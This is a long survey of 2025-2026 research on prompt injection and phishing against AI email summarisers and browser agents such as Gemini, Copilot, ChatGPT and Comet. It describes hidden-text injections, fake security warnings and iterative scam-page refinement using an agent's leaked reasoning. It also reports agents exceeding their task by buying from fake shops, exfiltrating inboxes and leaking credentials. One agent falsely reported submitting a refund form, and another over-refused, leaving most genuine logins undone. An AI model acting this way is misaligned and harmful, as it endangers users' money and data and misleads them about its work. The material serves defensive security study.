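People ask for summaries of all kinds of email, often by pressing a button, so an attack on summaries doesn't depend on guessing an employee's question, as the bank-details fraud does. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used such requests to make Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT put phishing messages into their replies. These were all staged demonstrations, and none of the researchers published a success rate.

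### From a hidden line to a false warning

The attacker hides a passage in an ordinary-looking email. The passage instructs the assistant to end its summary with a security warning, and supplies the wording and a phone number or link. When the recipient asks for a summary, the assistant summarises the visible text correctly and then adds the warning. A recipient who trusts the warning calls the number or follows the link, and hands over a password.

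The user takes the harmful step, as with the Bing Chat gift card in 2023, so removing an assistant's tools or making it ask for approval before it acts does not stop this attack.

### Gemini's email summaries

On 10 July 2025, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI products, published an outside researcher's attack on Gemini for Workspace, the version of Google's assistant built into Gmail and Google's other office programs. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) explains that the researcher hid an instruction in an email by setting it in white, zero-size type. When the recipient chose the option to summarise the email, the summary ended with a warning that their Gmail password had been compromised, and gave a phone number to call. The email contained no link or attachment for a spam filter to check.

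A tag around the hidden instruction presented it as coming from an administrator. Figueroa thinks this led Gemini to give it more authority than ordinary email text. That would fit the experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which a planted command worked far more often when the surrounding text made it look like the user's own. But Figueroa reports no test without the tag, so it isn't clear how much the tag contributed.

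A journalist soon repeated the attack and got Gemini to show a link to a phishing site in place of the phone number, according to Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*. The planted text also worked in the summaries that Gmail produces automatically for longer email threads, so the recipient would see the false warning without asking for a summary.

Google said it had seen no evidence of criminals using the method. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that Google said it defends against such attacks by keeping a growing collection of malicious prompts, training its models to resist them, and removing suspicious links from summaries. Removing links could stop the journalist's version of the attack, but it would not remove the phone number used in the original.

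Figueroa suggests checking finished summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. This could catch the false warning, but it could also flag the summary of a genuine bank message, which may need to include all three. Removing invisible text before the model reads the email interferes much less with summaries of genuine messages, since the sender never meant the recipient to read that text. It would stop this version of the attack, but not one that puts the instruction in visible text.

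### One Copilot, three ways to ask

Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026, describes the same kind of attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers tried it in three places where people can ask Copilot to summarise an email: Outlook's Summarize button, which puts a summary at the top of the message; Outlook's separate Copilot chat pane, at the side; and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and meeting program.

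Outlook's Summarize button blocked an obvious planted command. With a longer, more natural email, it sometimes ignored the command and summarized the email normally, but at other times it included parts of the planted text in the summary. The chat pane was more resistant and often ignored the command or refused to answer, although it followed the command in some email programs. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to produce a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end.

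The researchers then replaced their harmless test phrase with a phishing message. Copilot displayed an accurate summary, followed by a notice about a sign-in from an unrecognised device and a link to secure the account. A recipient had no obvious way to tell that the notice came from the email's sender, not Microsoft.

The differences between the three suggest that the product around the model affects whether the attack works, but they don't show which part is responsible. Microsoft may have used different models, operating instructions or filters in each place, or extracted the email's text differently. Permiso tested from outside and could not distinguish between these explanations.

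The chat pane followed the hidden instructions in some email programs but not in others, which is the best clue to why the results varied. Microsoft's investigation also found contributing factors outside the model, in how certain programs displayed content and handled links. However, Permiso doesn't report how many trials it ran, and a model can respond differently to the same email on different runs, so some of the variation could be chance.

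In one test, the planted text also made Copilot search for the user's last two Teams messages with a named colleague and put material from them into the attacker's link. Clicking the link would have sent that material to the attacker, even if the user entered nothing on the page that opened. The researchers caution that the result in a real company would depend on what Copilot could read and on the company's other security controls.

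Permiso reported the problem on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days and finished distributing its fixes on 11 March. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, gives the flaw a severity score of 7.1 out of 10. The score is based on a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity, which covers tampering with information, so it mostly reflects the data leak and not the false warning. A summary that showed nothing worse than a criminal's phone number might have scored lower, or not have met Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability.

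Microsoft later added a defence that works before Copilot reads the email. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365, its email security service, would look for planted instructions aimed at AI assistants and quarantine the emails flagged with the highest confidence. The company turned this on by default for customers with Defender's Plan 2 or a Microsoft 365 E5 subscription. When the filter catches an email, it protects the recipient whichever version of Copilot they use. However, it doesn't cover the other kinds of content that assistants summarise.

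### ChatGPhish: a web page in place of an email

In Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, researchers planted text on the introductory page of a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They opened the page in the Firefox browser and used a menu option to have ChatGPT summarise it.

The planted text was written as a formatting rule that required a normal summary followed by an account notice. ChatGPT followed the rule, describing the project and then announcing that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to click. The researchers got the same behaviour from a page about Kosovo that they hosted themselves, so the attack did not depend on GitHub. They also stress that Firefox was not at fault, since it only passed the page's content to ChatGPT.

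This route avoids companies' filters on incoming mail, but the attacker has to get people to visit the page and ask for a summary. An attacker who can edit a popular project page could rely on its existing visitors. Otherwise the attacker has to attract visitors, as an ordinary phishing site does.

In another version, the researchers replaced the link with a QR code. On a computer, a user can hover over a link to see its address, the browser may block a known phishing site, and a password manager may not fill in a password on a fake login page. These checks don't help when the user scans a code with a phone. Many phones do show the address before opening it, so a careful user may still notice that it is wrong.

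The QR code appeared because ChatGPT automatically loaded images from addresses in the summarised page. A third version used this to track readers. When ChatGPT displayed the reply, the request for the image gave the attacker the reader's IP address, some details of their browser and the time, without the reader clicking anything. A criminal could use this to learn that a particular target had read the page. Allowing images only from a few trusted sites, as Microsoft apparently did for Bing Chat in 2023, would block the QR code and the tracking image, but not the text link.

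Permiso first reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April 2026, and OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce it from the details given. After Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May, the report was marked "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of someone else's report. The duplicate status doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, and Permiso's timeline mentions no fix.

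### Radware's made-to-order checkout page

The Gemini and ChatGPhish attackers wrote their false warnings in advance. *The AI Is the Phisher*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack in which the assistant itself made a fake page to suit the user's request. Radware demonstrated the attack against Copilot and ChatGPT, planting the instructions in a shared document or in an email that the assistant read through a connected mailbox.

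In the example, the user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The assistant created a web page that imitated an Amazon checkout and linked to it with a message that the answer was ready. Clicking the link downloaded the page as a file. The user then had to open the file and fill in a form asking for an email address, password, shipping address and card details. Submitting the form sent these details to a server that the researchers controlled.

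The attacker no longer has to guess which company the victim deals with. If the user had asked about banking, the assistant could have produced a fake bank page instead. The fake page also has no public web address to add to a list of known phishing sites, but security software could still block the server that collects the data.

This attack requires much more of the victim than a phone call does. The victim has to download a file, open it and enter card details on a page whose address bar shows a file on their own computer. Radware argues that people are likely to comply because they asked the question and are waiting for the answer, but the researchers did not test this on users.

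In a second version, the planted text made the assistant gather information about the user from its memory or connected services and put it in the file. The information included the user's home address, phone number and usual times for visiting a café and returning home. Opening the file was enough to send these details out. A criminal could use them to make a later scam more convincing.

Radware reported the attack to Microsoft on 16 January 2026, and Microsoft passed the findings to the product team. OpenAI received the report on 31 January through Bugcrowd, a company that handles its bug reports, and classified it as "Not Applicable" four days later. OpenAI said Radware had not shown how the attack differed from other cases in which a criminal persuades someone to open a malicious file. Radware replied that in this attack the victim starts the conversation and gets the link from a system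 they already trust.

OpenAI's objection is reasonable about the last step, since opening a malicious file is an old danger. Radware's answer depends on people being less careful with a file from an assistant than with one from a stranger. When Radware retested the attack, it no longer worked on either product. Radware takes this as a sign that both had blocked the specific methods it used.

### Changing the display instead of the model

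Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher credited with finding the Copilot flaw, argues in TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally* that the best place to stop such messages is the software that displays the reply, because an attacker needs only one wording that gets past a model's defences. Ahmeti says this software should track where links and images came from. It could show links from a summarised page differently from the assistant's own, stop automatically loading outside images, and treat QR codes as links.

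These measures would have weakened most of ChatGPhish and made the link in Copilot's false sign-in notice look less official. They would do less against the original Gemini attack, which consisted of a sentence and a phone number. The display software receives finished text from the model and cannot easily separate sentences produced by a planted instruction from the rest.

The application could search the original email for any phone number that appears in the summary and, if it finds a match, label the number as coming from the sender. Blocking the number would be a mistake, because a summary of an email from a dentist or a plumber may need to include one. A label leaves the decision to the user, so its value depends on whether people notice and understand it.

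### Do people trust a warning more from an assistant?

Researchers who demonstrate these attacks generally assume that users trust AI-generated summaries. Ahmeti, quoted in TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, said that people have learned to distrust suspicious emails but that this scepticism "does not transfer to AI-generated summaries". Permiso had tested Copilot's responses but had not tested how users reacted to them.

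People may trust a phishing message more in a summary than in an email. The summary hides clues that people look for in an email, such as an odd sender address or clumsy layout, and it appears in a part of the screen that belongs to Google or Microsoft. But a warning about a stolen password would seem out of place in a summary of a supplier's newsletter. Some readers might also assume that the warning was part of the email and judge it as they would any other message from that sender.

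The claim that people trust a false warning more in an assistant's summary than in an email remains untested in the studies discussed here. A direct test would show the same warning to some people in an email and to others in a summary, then compare how many called the number or clicked the link. *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection*, a study of people who used a chatbot to help identify spam, also found limited earlier work on how such assistants affect people's behaviour around email security.

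The closest comparison is a study that predates these products, *Alexa in Phishingland* (Sharevski and Jachim, 2021). Amazon's voice assistant read emails aloud to 52 people, who judged whether the emails were phishing, and another 52 people judged the same emails on a screen. Any difference between the groups could come from listening instead of reading, and not from trust in the assistant. Both groups also knew that they were judging emails, whereas a reader can mistake a planted warning in a summary for the assistant's own.

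Other experiments looked at how people handle automated security advice. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, an online survey of 489 people, advice about the email they were looking at helped more than general advice about phishing. This suggests that people use what an automated system tells them about an email. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which 15 people received advice on subjects such as passwords and firewalls from both a good and a malicious security chatbot. Because all the advice came from chatbots, the experiment could not show whether it would have been less persuasive in an email.

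*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of compromised assistants. The researchers gave 303 people realistic tasks to complete with an agent, without telling them it had been tampered with. Each person did three of nine tasks, which included choosing a job candidate and answering email. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered yes or said they were unsure, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. When an alert interrupted people at the suspicious moment, the share who noticed something rose to 25%.

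In the email task, a malicious message made the agent send out private information and then delete the evidence. Only 9.3% of people who saw just the disclaimer noticed anything wrong, compared with 15% of those who saw the interrupting alert. Li and colleagues attribute the small improvement to the effort of checking whether an email is genuine. Alerts helped far more in tasks where people could check the agent's work quickly, such as reviewing a cover letter.

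These results show that people often miss an assistant's misbehaviour, but they don't show that people would believe a false warning. In the email task, the agent concealed what it had done, whereas a phishing summary has to show the user its message, which the user can then question. People who reported low trust in the agent's output during a task were more likely to notice an attack (23.2%, against 7.0% for the rest). Trust may have made people less alert, or noticing something odd may have made them trust the agent less.

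The study also found that people who saw the stronger warnings but missed the attack often trusted the system more afterward. Some explained that the alerts made them feel safer because they took them as a sign that the product was well protected. A false security notice in a summary might increase trust in the same way, but Li and colleagues tested only genuine alerts.

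## The Comet browser, the fake shop and the fake bank, 2025–2026

A browser agent can act on a phishing message itself, whereas a chatbot or email assistant that shows one still needs its user to act. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, released Comet, a browser with such an agent, in July 2025. The agent works inside the user's own browser, where the user may already be logged in to email, shops and a bank.

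Guardio's *Scamlexity*, published that August, describes three staged tests of Comet: a purchase from a fake shop, an email from a fake bank and a fake CAPTCHA. The researchers chose Comet because they considered it the only publicly available browser that carried out whole tasks by itself. Guardio sells protection against online scams, and it mainly recommended that AI browsers include the kinds of checks it sells. That gives it a reason to dramatize the results, although it also reports runs in which Comet behaved well.

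### The fake Walmart

The researchers made the shop with Lovable, a tool that builds websites from written descriptions. A single prompt produced an imitation Walmart store with product listings and a working checkout. In the scenario, a person reaches the shop through a misleading advertisement, a spam email or a manipulated search result, and asks Comet to buy an Apple Watch.

Comet read the page's code, found the watch and added it to the cart. It then filled in the address and card details saved in the browser and bought it without asking for confirmation. It ignored several warning signs, including an odd logo and web address, according to Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers*. Google Safe Browsing, a service that warns browsers about dangerous sites, didn't block the shop. This was a weak test of Safe Browsing, because the researchers had made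 the site and no victim had reported it yet.

Comet did not buy the watch in every run; sometimes it refused, and sometimes it asked the person to complete the checkout. Guardio does not report the number of runs or the success rate, so the test shows that Comet could give a card number to a fake shop, but not how often it would.

The user could have stepped in at the checkout if Comet had always paused there. They could also have stepped in earlier, since they had opened the shop before asking Comet to buy anything. Comet could have taken the request as a sign that the user trusted the site. Moonlock's *AI browsers are clueless about phishing and scams, study finds* similarly notes that some of the tests heavily led the browser towards a particular action.

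An AI product may also choose the shop. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a study in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there and 9% warned against it. Podqi did not test purchases, but a user who lets an assistant both find the shop and pay may never look at the site.

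### The email from Wells Fargo

The bank test had the browser go through an inbox and deal with whatever needed doing, another job that companies advertise for AI browsers. The researchers posed as an investment manager at Wells Fargo, an American bank, and sent an email from a new ProtonMail address. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days and that Safe Browsing still did not flag.

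Comet marked the email as a task from the bank and opened the link without checking the address. It then treated the fake login page as genuine.

Press accounts differ on whether Comet then entered the bank credentials itself. Engadget wrote that Comet "blithely dumped a bank username and password into the phishing site", and iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* also reported that Comet filled them in automatically. According to Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams*, Comet prompted the user for them instead.

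Guardio's own text supports the second version, since it says Comet "prompted the user to enter credentials, even helping fill in the form". Guardio does not describe Comet finding a saved password and submitting it alone. In explaining the danger, Guardio also assumes that a person sees the login page and trusts it because the assistant opened it.

The user could still have checked the web address and refused to log in. But Comet had already taken them past two earlier warning signs, the sender's address and the link itself. In the shop test, Comet also supplied the card details, so the user didn't get to make the final decision either.

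### The fake CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to check that a visitor is a person. In a scam called ClickFix, a fake CAPTCHA tricks people into running harmful code on their computers. Guardio adapted the idea for agents and called its version PromptFix.

In this scenario, the user receives a message, supposedly from their doctor, with a link to blood test results, and asks Comet to deal with it. The linked page shows what looks like an ordinary CAPTCHA checkbox. Comet should then stop and ask the user to complete it.

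The page also contained hidden text that described the CAPTCHA as a special kind that an AI agent could solve for its user by clicking a button. Comet clicked the button, and a file downloaded to the computer. A person could have stepped in at the CAPTCHA, but the hidden text led Comet to continue without waiting.

The demonstration ended with the download of a harmless file and involved no payment or stolen login. A criminal could have used a malicious file instead, for example to steal passwords. Guardio suggests that the same method could make an agent send emails or share the user's files, but it did not report testing either.

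### A credulous agent and a hijacked one

Only the CAPTCHA test was prompt injection, because the attacker planted text on the page that changed what Comet did. The fake shop and the bank email were ordinary scams aimed at people and contained no instructions planted for the agent. In those two tests, Comet carried out its user's task but accepted a false claim about who was behind the page or the email.

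Guardio draws this distinction, but some of the coverage does not. Hackread's headline, *AI Browsers Can Be Tricked Into Paying Fake Stores in PromptFix Attack*, attributes the fake purchase to the injection technique. The Hacker News (2025) likewise presents PromptFix as the technique that lures agents to phishing pages and lookalike shops.

One way to tell the two faults apart is to check whether the attack depends on text written for the agent. Without the hidden text in the CAPTCHA page, nothing on the page would lead Comet to do anything but stop and call its user. The fake Walmart collects the card number without any such text.

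The bank email is a less obvious case, because it invited its reader to follow a link and Comet did so. But the email was written for a bank customer, and the user had asked Comet to handle the inbox. Following the link would have been part of that job if the email had really come from the bank, but Comet was wrong about who had sent it.

An agent that accepts fake sites and emails as real needs better evidence of who is behind them. A filter that searches for planted instructions would find none in the fake shop. The agent could instead check whether a web address belongs to Walmart, or whether a bank would write from a ProtonMail account. Guardio recommends building phishing detection, site reputation checks and alerts for imitation addresses into the agent's decisions.

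Existing lists of dangerous sites can supply only part of this evidence. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that Safe Browsing flags fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average delay of 4.5 days. LayerX, a browser security company, compared the phishing protection built into several browsers. Microsoft's Edge did best, with 54% accuracy, and Comet scored much lower.

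Checking a site's reputation does little to protect an agent from hijacking, because an attacker can plant text on a legitimate site. Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated this against Comet in August 2025 with a Reddit post. If a user asked Comet to summarise the page, a command in the post could make the agent help an attacker take over the user's Perplexity account. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* attributes the flaw to Comet passing part of the page to its model without separating that text from the user's instructions.

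Defenses against hijacking separate untrusted content from instructions, detect planted commands, and limit what the agent can do after reading untrusted content. Even if these all worked perfectly, Comet could still buy a watch from a fake Walmart, because its user had asked it to buy one. Asking the user to confirm a payment could interrupt either kind of attack, but the user would then have to spot the fraud, perhaps without seeing the warning signs.

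### The audit before the launch

Before releasing Comet, Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test whether the browser could be hijacked. Trail of Bits tested it in April 2025 and published an account in February 2026, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*. The auditors first mapped how data could move between the user's computer, which holds the browsing history and logged-in sessions, and Perplexity's servers, which run the agent. The agent's tools for opening web addresses, controlling the browser and searching its history connected the two.

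The auditors then staged several demonstration attacks with the same goal. A user asked Comet to summarise a page the attacker controlled, and Comet sent the contents of the user's Gmail inbox to the attacker. An attacker could use such mail for invoice fraud. Trail of Bits gives no success rates.

The attacks used four kinds of planted text, alone or in combination: text that looked like instructions for summarising the page, an invented security check for the agent to complete, imitation system messages and imitation user messages. In several attacks, the planted text sent Comet to an address that appeared to be part of the same site but redirected to Gmail. Because the user was logged in, Comet could read their email, and it copied the email text to the attacker's site as though this were a step in the task.

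A browser rule called the same-origin policy normally prevents one website from reading another. An agent can get around the rule without breaking it, because the agent reads both sites and carries information between them. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington paper based on early 2026 tests of Comet and other AI browsers, concludes that in such cases the policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

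In one attack, the auditors accidentally misspelled words in a fake system warning, and Comet obeyed it. When they corrected the spelling, Comet recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. This fits Ye and colleagues' suggestion that models resist injections by recognising familiar attack patterns. A single example can't confirm that explanation, but it shows that Comet's resistance could depend on details unrelated to how dangerous an injection was.

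### Perplexity's response

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said that the auditors' work had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Later tests suggest that Perplexity had fixed particular attacks but not the underlying weakness. Trail of Bits had used a fake CAPTCHA in April, and Guardio hijacked the released browser with a different one in August. Brave's attack, like those in the audit, began with a request to summarise a page.

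In November 2025 Perplexity changed Comet so that it pauses and asks permission before logging in to an account or making a purchase, The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* reports. Users can also choose whether to do a task themselves, let Comet do it once or give it lasting permission. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, presented the changes as an improvement in transparency. LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* quotes him saying that Comet would also show clearly when the agent was active and what it was doing.

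A reliable pause before purchases would have given Guardio's shopper a chance to stop. It would have helped less with the bank email, since Comet was already asking the user to log in. It is also unclear how consistently Comet pauses. Reviewers for the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, had not seen Comet ask for approval, although they noted that users could pause or stop it at any time. They may have reviewed an earlier version or tried only tasks that did not require permission.

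Perplexity also worked on detecting planted instructions. With researchers at Purdue University, it published a collection of test pages containing injections, described in *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025). A successor collection, described in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), relies mostly on injections found on live websites. The researchers started with over a million suspicious pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three AI models classified about 58,000 of them as containing a real attempt to redirect an agent, and 32,187 remained after further checks. The paper does not trace any of these attempts to a victim or a loss.

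The researchers paired each attacked page with a copy that was identical except that it had no injection. They trained a small detector on these pairs so that it would respond to the injection and not to the page's subject or style. The text version wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.40% of clean pages, depending on the input format. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general-purpose model in the comparison, wrongly flagged about 14 to 15%. In a browser, a detector that keeps blocking clean pages will annoy users until they turn it off.

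The study also found that a model can follow an injection even if it is able to recognise it as an attack. When a model had followed an injection during a task, it identified that injection as an attack 74% of the time in a separate test. This is a good reason to screen a page before the agent starts work on it rather than rely on the agent to notice an attack during the task.

This work addresses only hijacking, and other hijacking weaknesses continued to appear in 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Zenity Labs had used meeting invitations to make Comet steal files or take over a user's 1Password account, which stores passwords, and that Perplexity had since addressed the problems. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that, in a June demonstration, LayerX got six browser agents and plugins, including Comet, to send login credentials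 to an attacker. LayerX said that Perplexity had closed its report without acting.

### A scam page refined with the agent's own reasoning

Guardio tested Comet again in March 2026 with a staged phishing attack that also relied on Comet trusting a fake page. In Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering*, the user has received a message from an online pet shop and asks Comet to log in to their account and submit a refund form. The shop's login page is fake, and Guardio describes no instructions planted for the agent.

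The researchers deliberately started with a poor imitation, and Comet warned that it looked like phishing. They recorded the data passing between the browser and Perplexity's servers, which showed more of the agent's reasoning than the chat window did. Another AI program used Comet's objections to revise the page, then tested the new version with the same request.

Comet accepted the fourth version, less than four minutes after the process began. It handed over the login details and reported that it had submitted a refund form that did not exist. Guardio doesn't mention Comet asking the user for confirmation. The user's request to log in may have counted as permission, in which case a pause before logins would not have helped.

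Guardio argues that a page refined in this way would work on everyone who uses the same agent. An attacker could refine the page on their own copy of Comet without alerting any victim. But Guardio describes only one complete run, with one scam and one wording of the request. It does not report retesting the finished page, either with other users' requests or after an update to Comet. Its shop test had produced different outcomes from the same request, so one success does not show that the page would work reliably.

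The experiment does show the weakness of testing an agent only against scams that criminals have already written. Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect with planted instructions. Their original injections succeeded on at most 4% of 1,024 tasks against each of seven models. They then had an AI system revise each failed injection based on the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task. Success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and 95% against Kimi K2, the least resistant.

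Guardio proposes that agents stop without explaining exactly why. This would give an attacker less useful feedback, though the attacker could still learn something from whether the agent stopped. It would also leave an honest user unable to tell a real danger from a false alarm. As a compromise, the agent could give the user a short reason while the company keeps the detailed reasoning on its servers.

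### Agents on rebuilt scam sites

Guardio tested one browser on a few pages. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues published a much broader controlled experiment on how agents respond to scams that contain no injected instructions. They rebuilt 363 scam websites from reported cases, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental frauds, and ran them on their own computers so that no money or personal data could reach a criminal. They also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way to check that agents weren't refusing everything.

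Each agent started on the site with an ordinary request from its user. The researchers made sure a sign of the fraud appeared before the final step, such as a payment, because an agent cannot be expected to detect a shop that looks normal and never delivers. They counted the agent as deceived if it took that final step, whatever it told the user.

The six models fell for between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the scams. On the legitimate sites, every model completed at least 94% of its tasks. The test did not include Comet or the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

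The agents usually had the knowledge to avoid the scams. When the researchers instead asked whether a site was legitimate, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. In 45% of the cases where an agent fell for a scam, it had first mentioned a specific risk. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private landlord, then paid it even though the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent.

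When agents voiced a concern but continued anyway, the reason they gave most often was the user's request. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it, while others read the same kind of request as a limit on what they could accept, and stopped. These stated reasons may not be why the agents acted as they did, but they suggest that agents may go along with scams partly because they assume the user has already approved the payment, even when they see that it is suspicious.

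For three of the models, the researchers added a sentence to the request warning that some sites might be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. The share of scams that succeeded fell by 24 percentage points, while completion of legitimate tasks fell by 3. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. The warning appears to work by making the check part of the task, and a browser could include that check by default.

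Neither Guardio's tests nor the larger experiment compared agents with human shoppers, so they can't confirm Guardio's claim that agents lack people's instinctive scepticism. Many people fall for fake shops too, so an agent that falls for 11% of scams might be safer than some of its users. The agents went ahead with 28% of scams that involved a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for login credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

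## Experiments with deceptive websites: stolen logins and gradual fraud, 2026

The agents that Wu and colleagues tested on rebuilt scam sites often paid fraudsters but rarely gave them login details. Three months earlier, *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had reported a controlled experiment in which browser agents gave sensitive details to a fake login page in most trials. Unlike the rebuilt scam sites, the experiment's pages contained text planted to convince an agent that it had to log in, even when its task did not require it.

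### A login the task did not need

In LoginTrap, the attacker copies a real web page and adds a pop-up that presents logging in as necessary to continue. The pop-up has a login button and a close button. The login button leads to a form that the attacker also controls, with an introduction that matches the copied page. The attacker doesn't know the user's request, the agent and model in use, or the agent's safety rules.

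Guo and colleagues write the agent's loop of observation and action as a formula. At each step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ based on its observation sₜ (the page's text or code and a screenshot), the user's task T, background information B about the user, and the history Hₜ of earlier observations and actions:

aₜ = Π(sₜ, T, B, Hₜ)

Here Π stands for the agent and its model together. The attacker can change only the page, so the observation becomes s′ₜ while the other inputs stay the same:

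a′ₜ = Π(s′ₜ, T, B, Hₜ)

The pop-up is meant to make the agent click the login button (action a′ₜ). The next page then shows a form asking for details in B, which the agent can copy into the form.

Since the attacker doesn't know the task T, the message has to suit any task that might bring an agent to that page. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write candidate messages based on the page's content. GPT-4o also predicted how an agent with a harmless task would respond, once with a reminder to avoid suspicious instructions and once without. If it predicted a click on the login button both times, the researchers kept the message. Otherwise, their program revised the message and tried again.

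### What LoginTrap measured

The researchers copied 80 real pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service sites. They paired the copies with 1,175 ordinary tasks from Mind2Web, an existing collection of web tasks, and allowed the agent five steps per task. An attack succeeded if the agent entered fictitious sensitive details from its background information into the attacker's form. The researchers judged this from a log of the agent's actions, not from the agent's account of them.

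Guo and colleagues first tested four models in the open-source agent Browser Use. On average, the agent clicked the login button in 93% of tasks and gave away details in 86%. The models differed mainly in what they did after the click. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 usually filled in the form, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often left it incomplete, stopped early or went back to the user's task. The researchers suggest that being good at finishing tasks can make an agent more vulnerable, because an agent that accepts the login as part of its task will go on to complete it.

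The researchers then kept GPT-4o as the model and compared three agent designs: Browser Use, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern. The attack's average success rate was 79%, ranging from 68% to 89%. Skyvern has a separate component that checks the agent's progress, but this did not prevent the attack. The researchers think it may even have helped the agent complete the login once the login had become part of the plan. GPT-4o had helped choose the pop-up messages, so this comparison is a weaker test of how well the attack works when the attacker doesn't know which model the agent uses.

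The researchers picked three tasks for each page and ran each task three times. Against Browser Use, every page succeeded at least once in nine attempts with each of the four models. A few pages never succeeded against the other two designs.

Guo and colleagues also tried defences in the user's request, the agent's operating instructions, and a check on the agent's actions. They conclude that these reduced the leaks but did not stop them. Their published evaluation gives no success rates for the defences, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

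### What the 86% leaves out

The experiment measured only the last part of a theft. The agent was already going to work on the attacker's page, and the researchers had put the user's details in its background information. In real use, an attacker would first have to bring the agent to the page, and the agent would need to have something worth stealing. As an invented example, if 1 agent in 100 reached such a page and half of those had the details, an 86% success rate would mean a theft from about 0.4% of all agents (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.86). LoginTrap does not estimate either of the first two figures.

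Leaking sensitive details other than a working password also counted as a success. But the five-step limit may have hidden some leaks by cutting off agents that were still working through the form.

Wu and colleagues started from a similar setup but got a very different result. In some of their tasks, the user's instructions supplied a password, a security code or a wallet's recovery phrase, and no agent submitted one to a scam site. Their models were newer, and every site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step, whereas LoginTrap's pop-ups had been selected to look like a normal part of the page. Neither study tested its models on the other's pages, so it isn't clear which of these differences mattered most.

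In other tests, newer models still give passwords to fake login pages. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on simulated pages for invented banks, shops and other services. When the user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest leak rate, giving away account details in 19.9% of phishing cases, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had the highest, at 76.7%. Unlike LoginTrap's users, these users had implied that the link was safe by asking the agent to use it.

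When the agents only had to sort an inbox, they leaked less but also ignored many genuine requests. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but the share of genuine logins it left undone rose from 6.6% to 88.3%, so an agent can have a low leak rate because it does very little.

### Asking the model to check the address

A copied page can look exactly like the original, but the attacker has to host it at a different web address. Ahmed and colleagues gave agents the official addresses and told them to compare addresses before logging in. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and the share of genuine logins it did not complete fell from 25.0% to 1.6%. Most of the other models also improved on both measures. With a tool that compared the addresses for it, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell slightly further, to 18.8%.

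Many of the remaining leaks involved pages that displayed the right site name but used an unencrypted connection, which someone on the same network could read or alter. Opus 4.8 leaked details in 90.6% of these cases and in 9.4% of those with a misspelled name. The researchers used eight warning signs equally often, so an agent that always missed the unencrypted connection but caught the rest would leak in 12.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 leaked in exactly 12.5% with either form of help, which suggests that unencrypted pages were its main remaining weakness. LoginTrap's attacker could not exploit this gap, because the copied page is not at the real site's address.

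A model can also misread a web address because it reads the words in it as ordinary language. Only the registered part of an address shows who controls the site, and the owner can put almost anything before or after it, including a claim that the link is official. Kong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested 11 kinds of deceptive link on groups of cooperating agents, in which one compromised agent recommended a link and another judged it. They counted an attack as successful when the group accepted the link, so no agent visited a site or lost a password.

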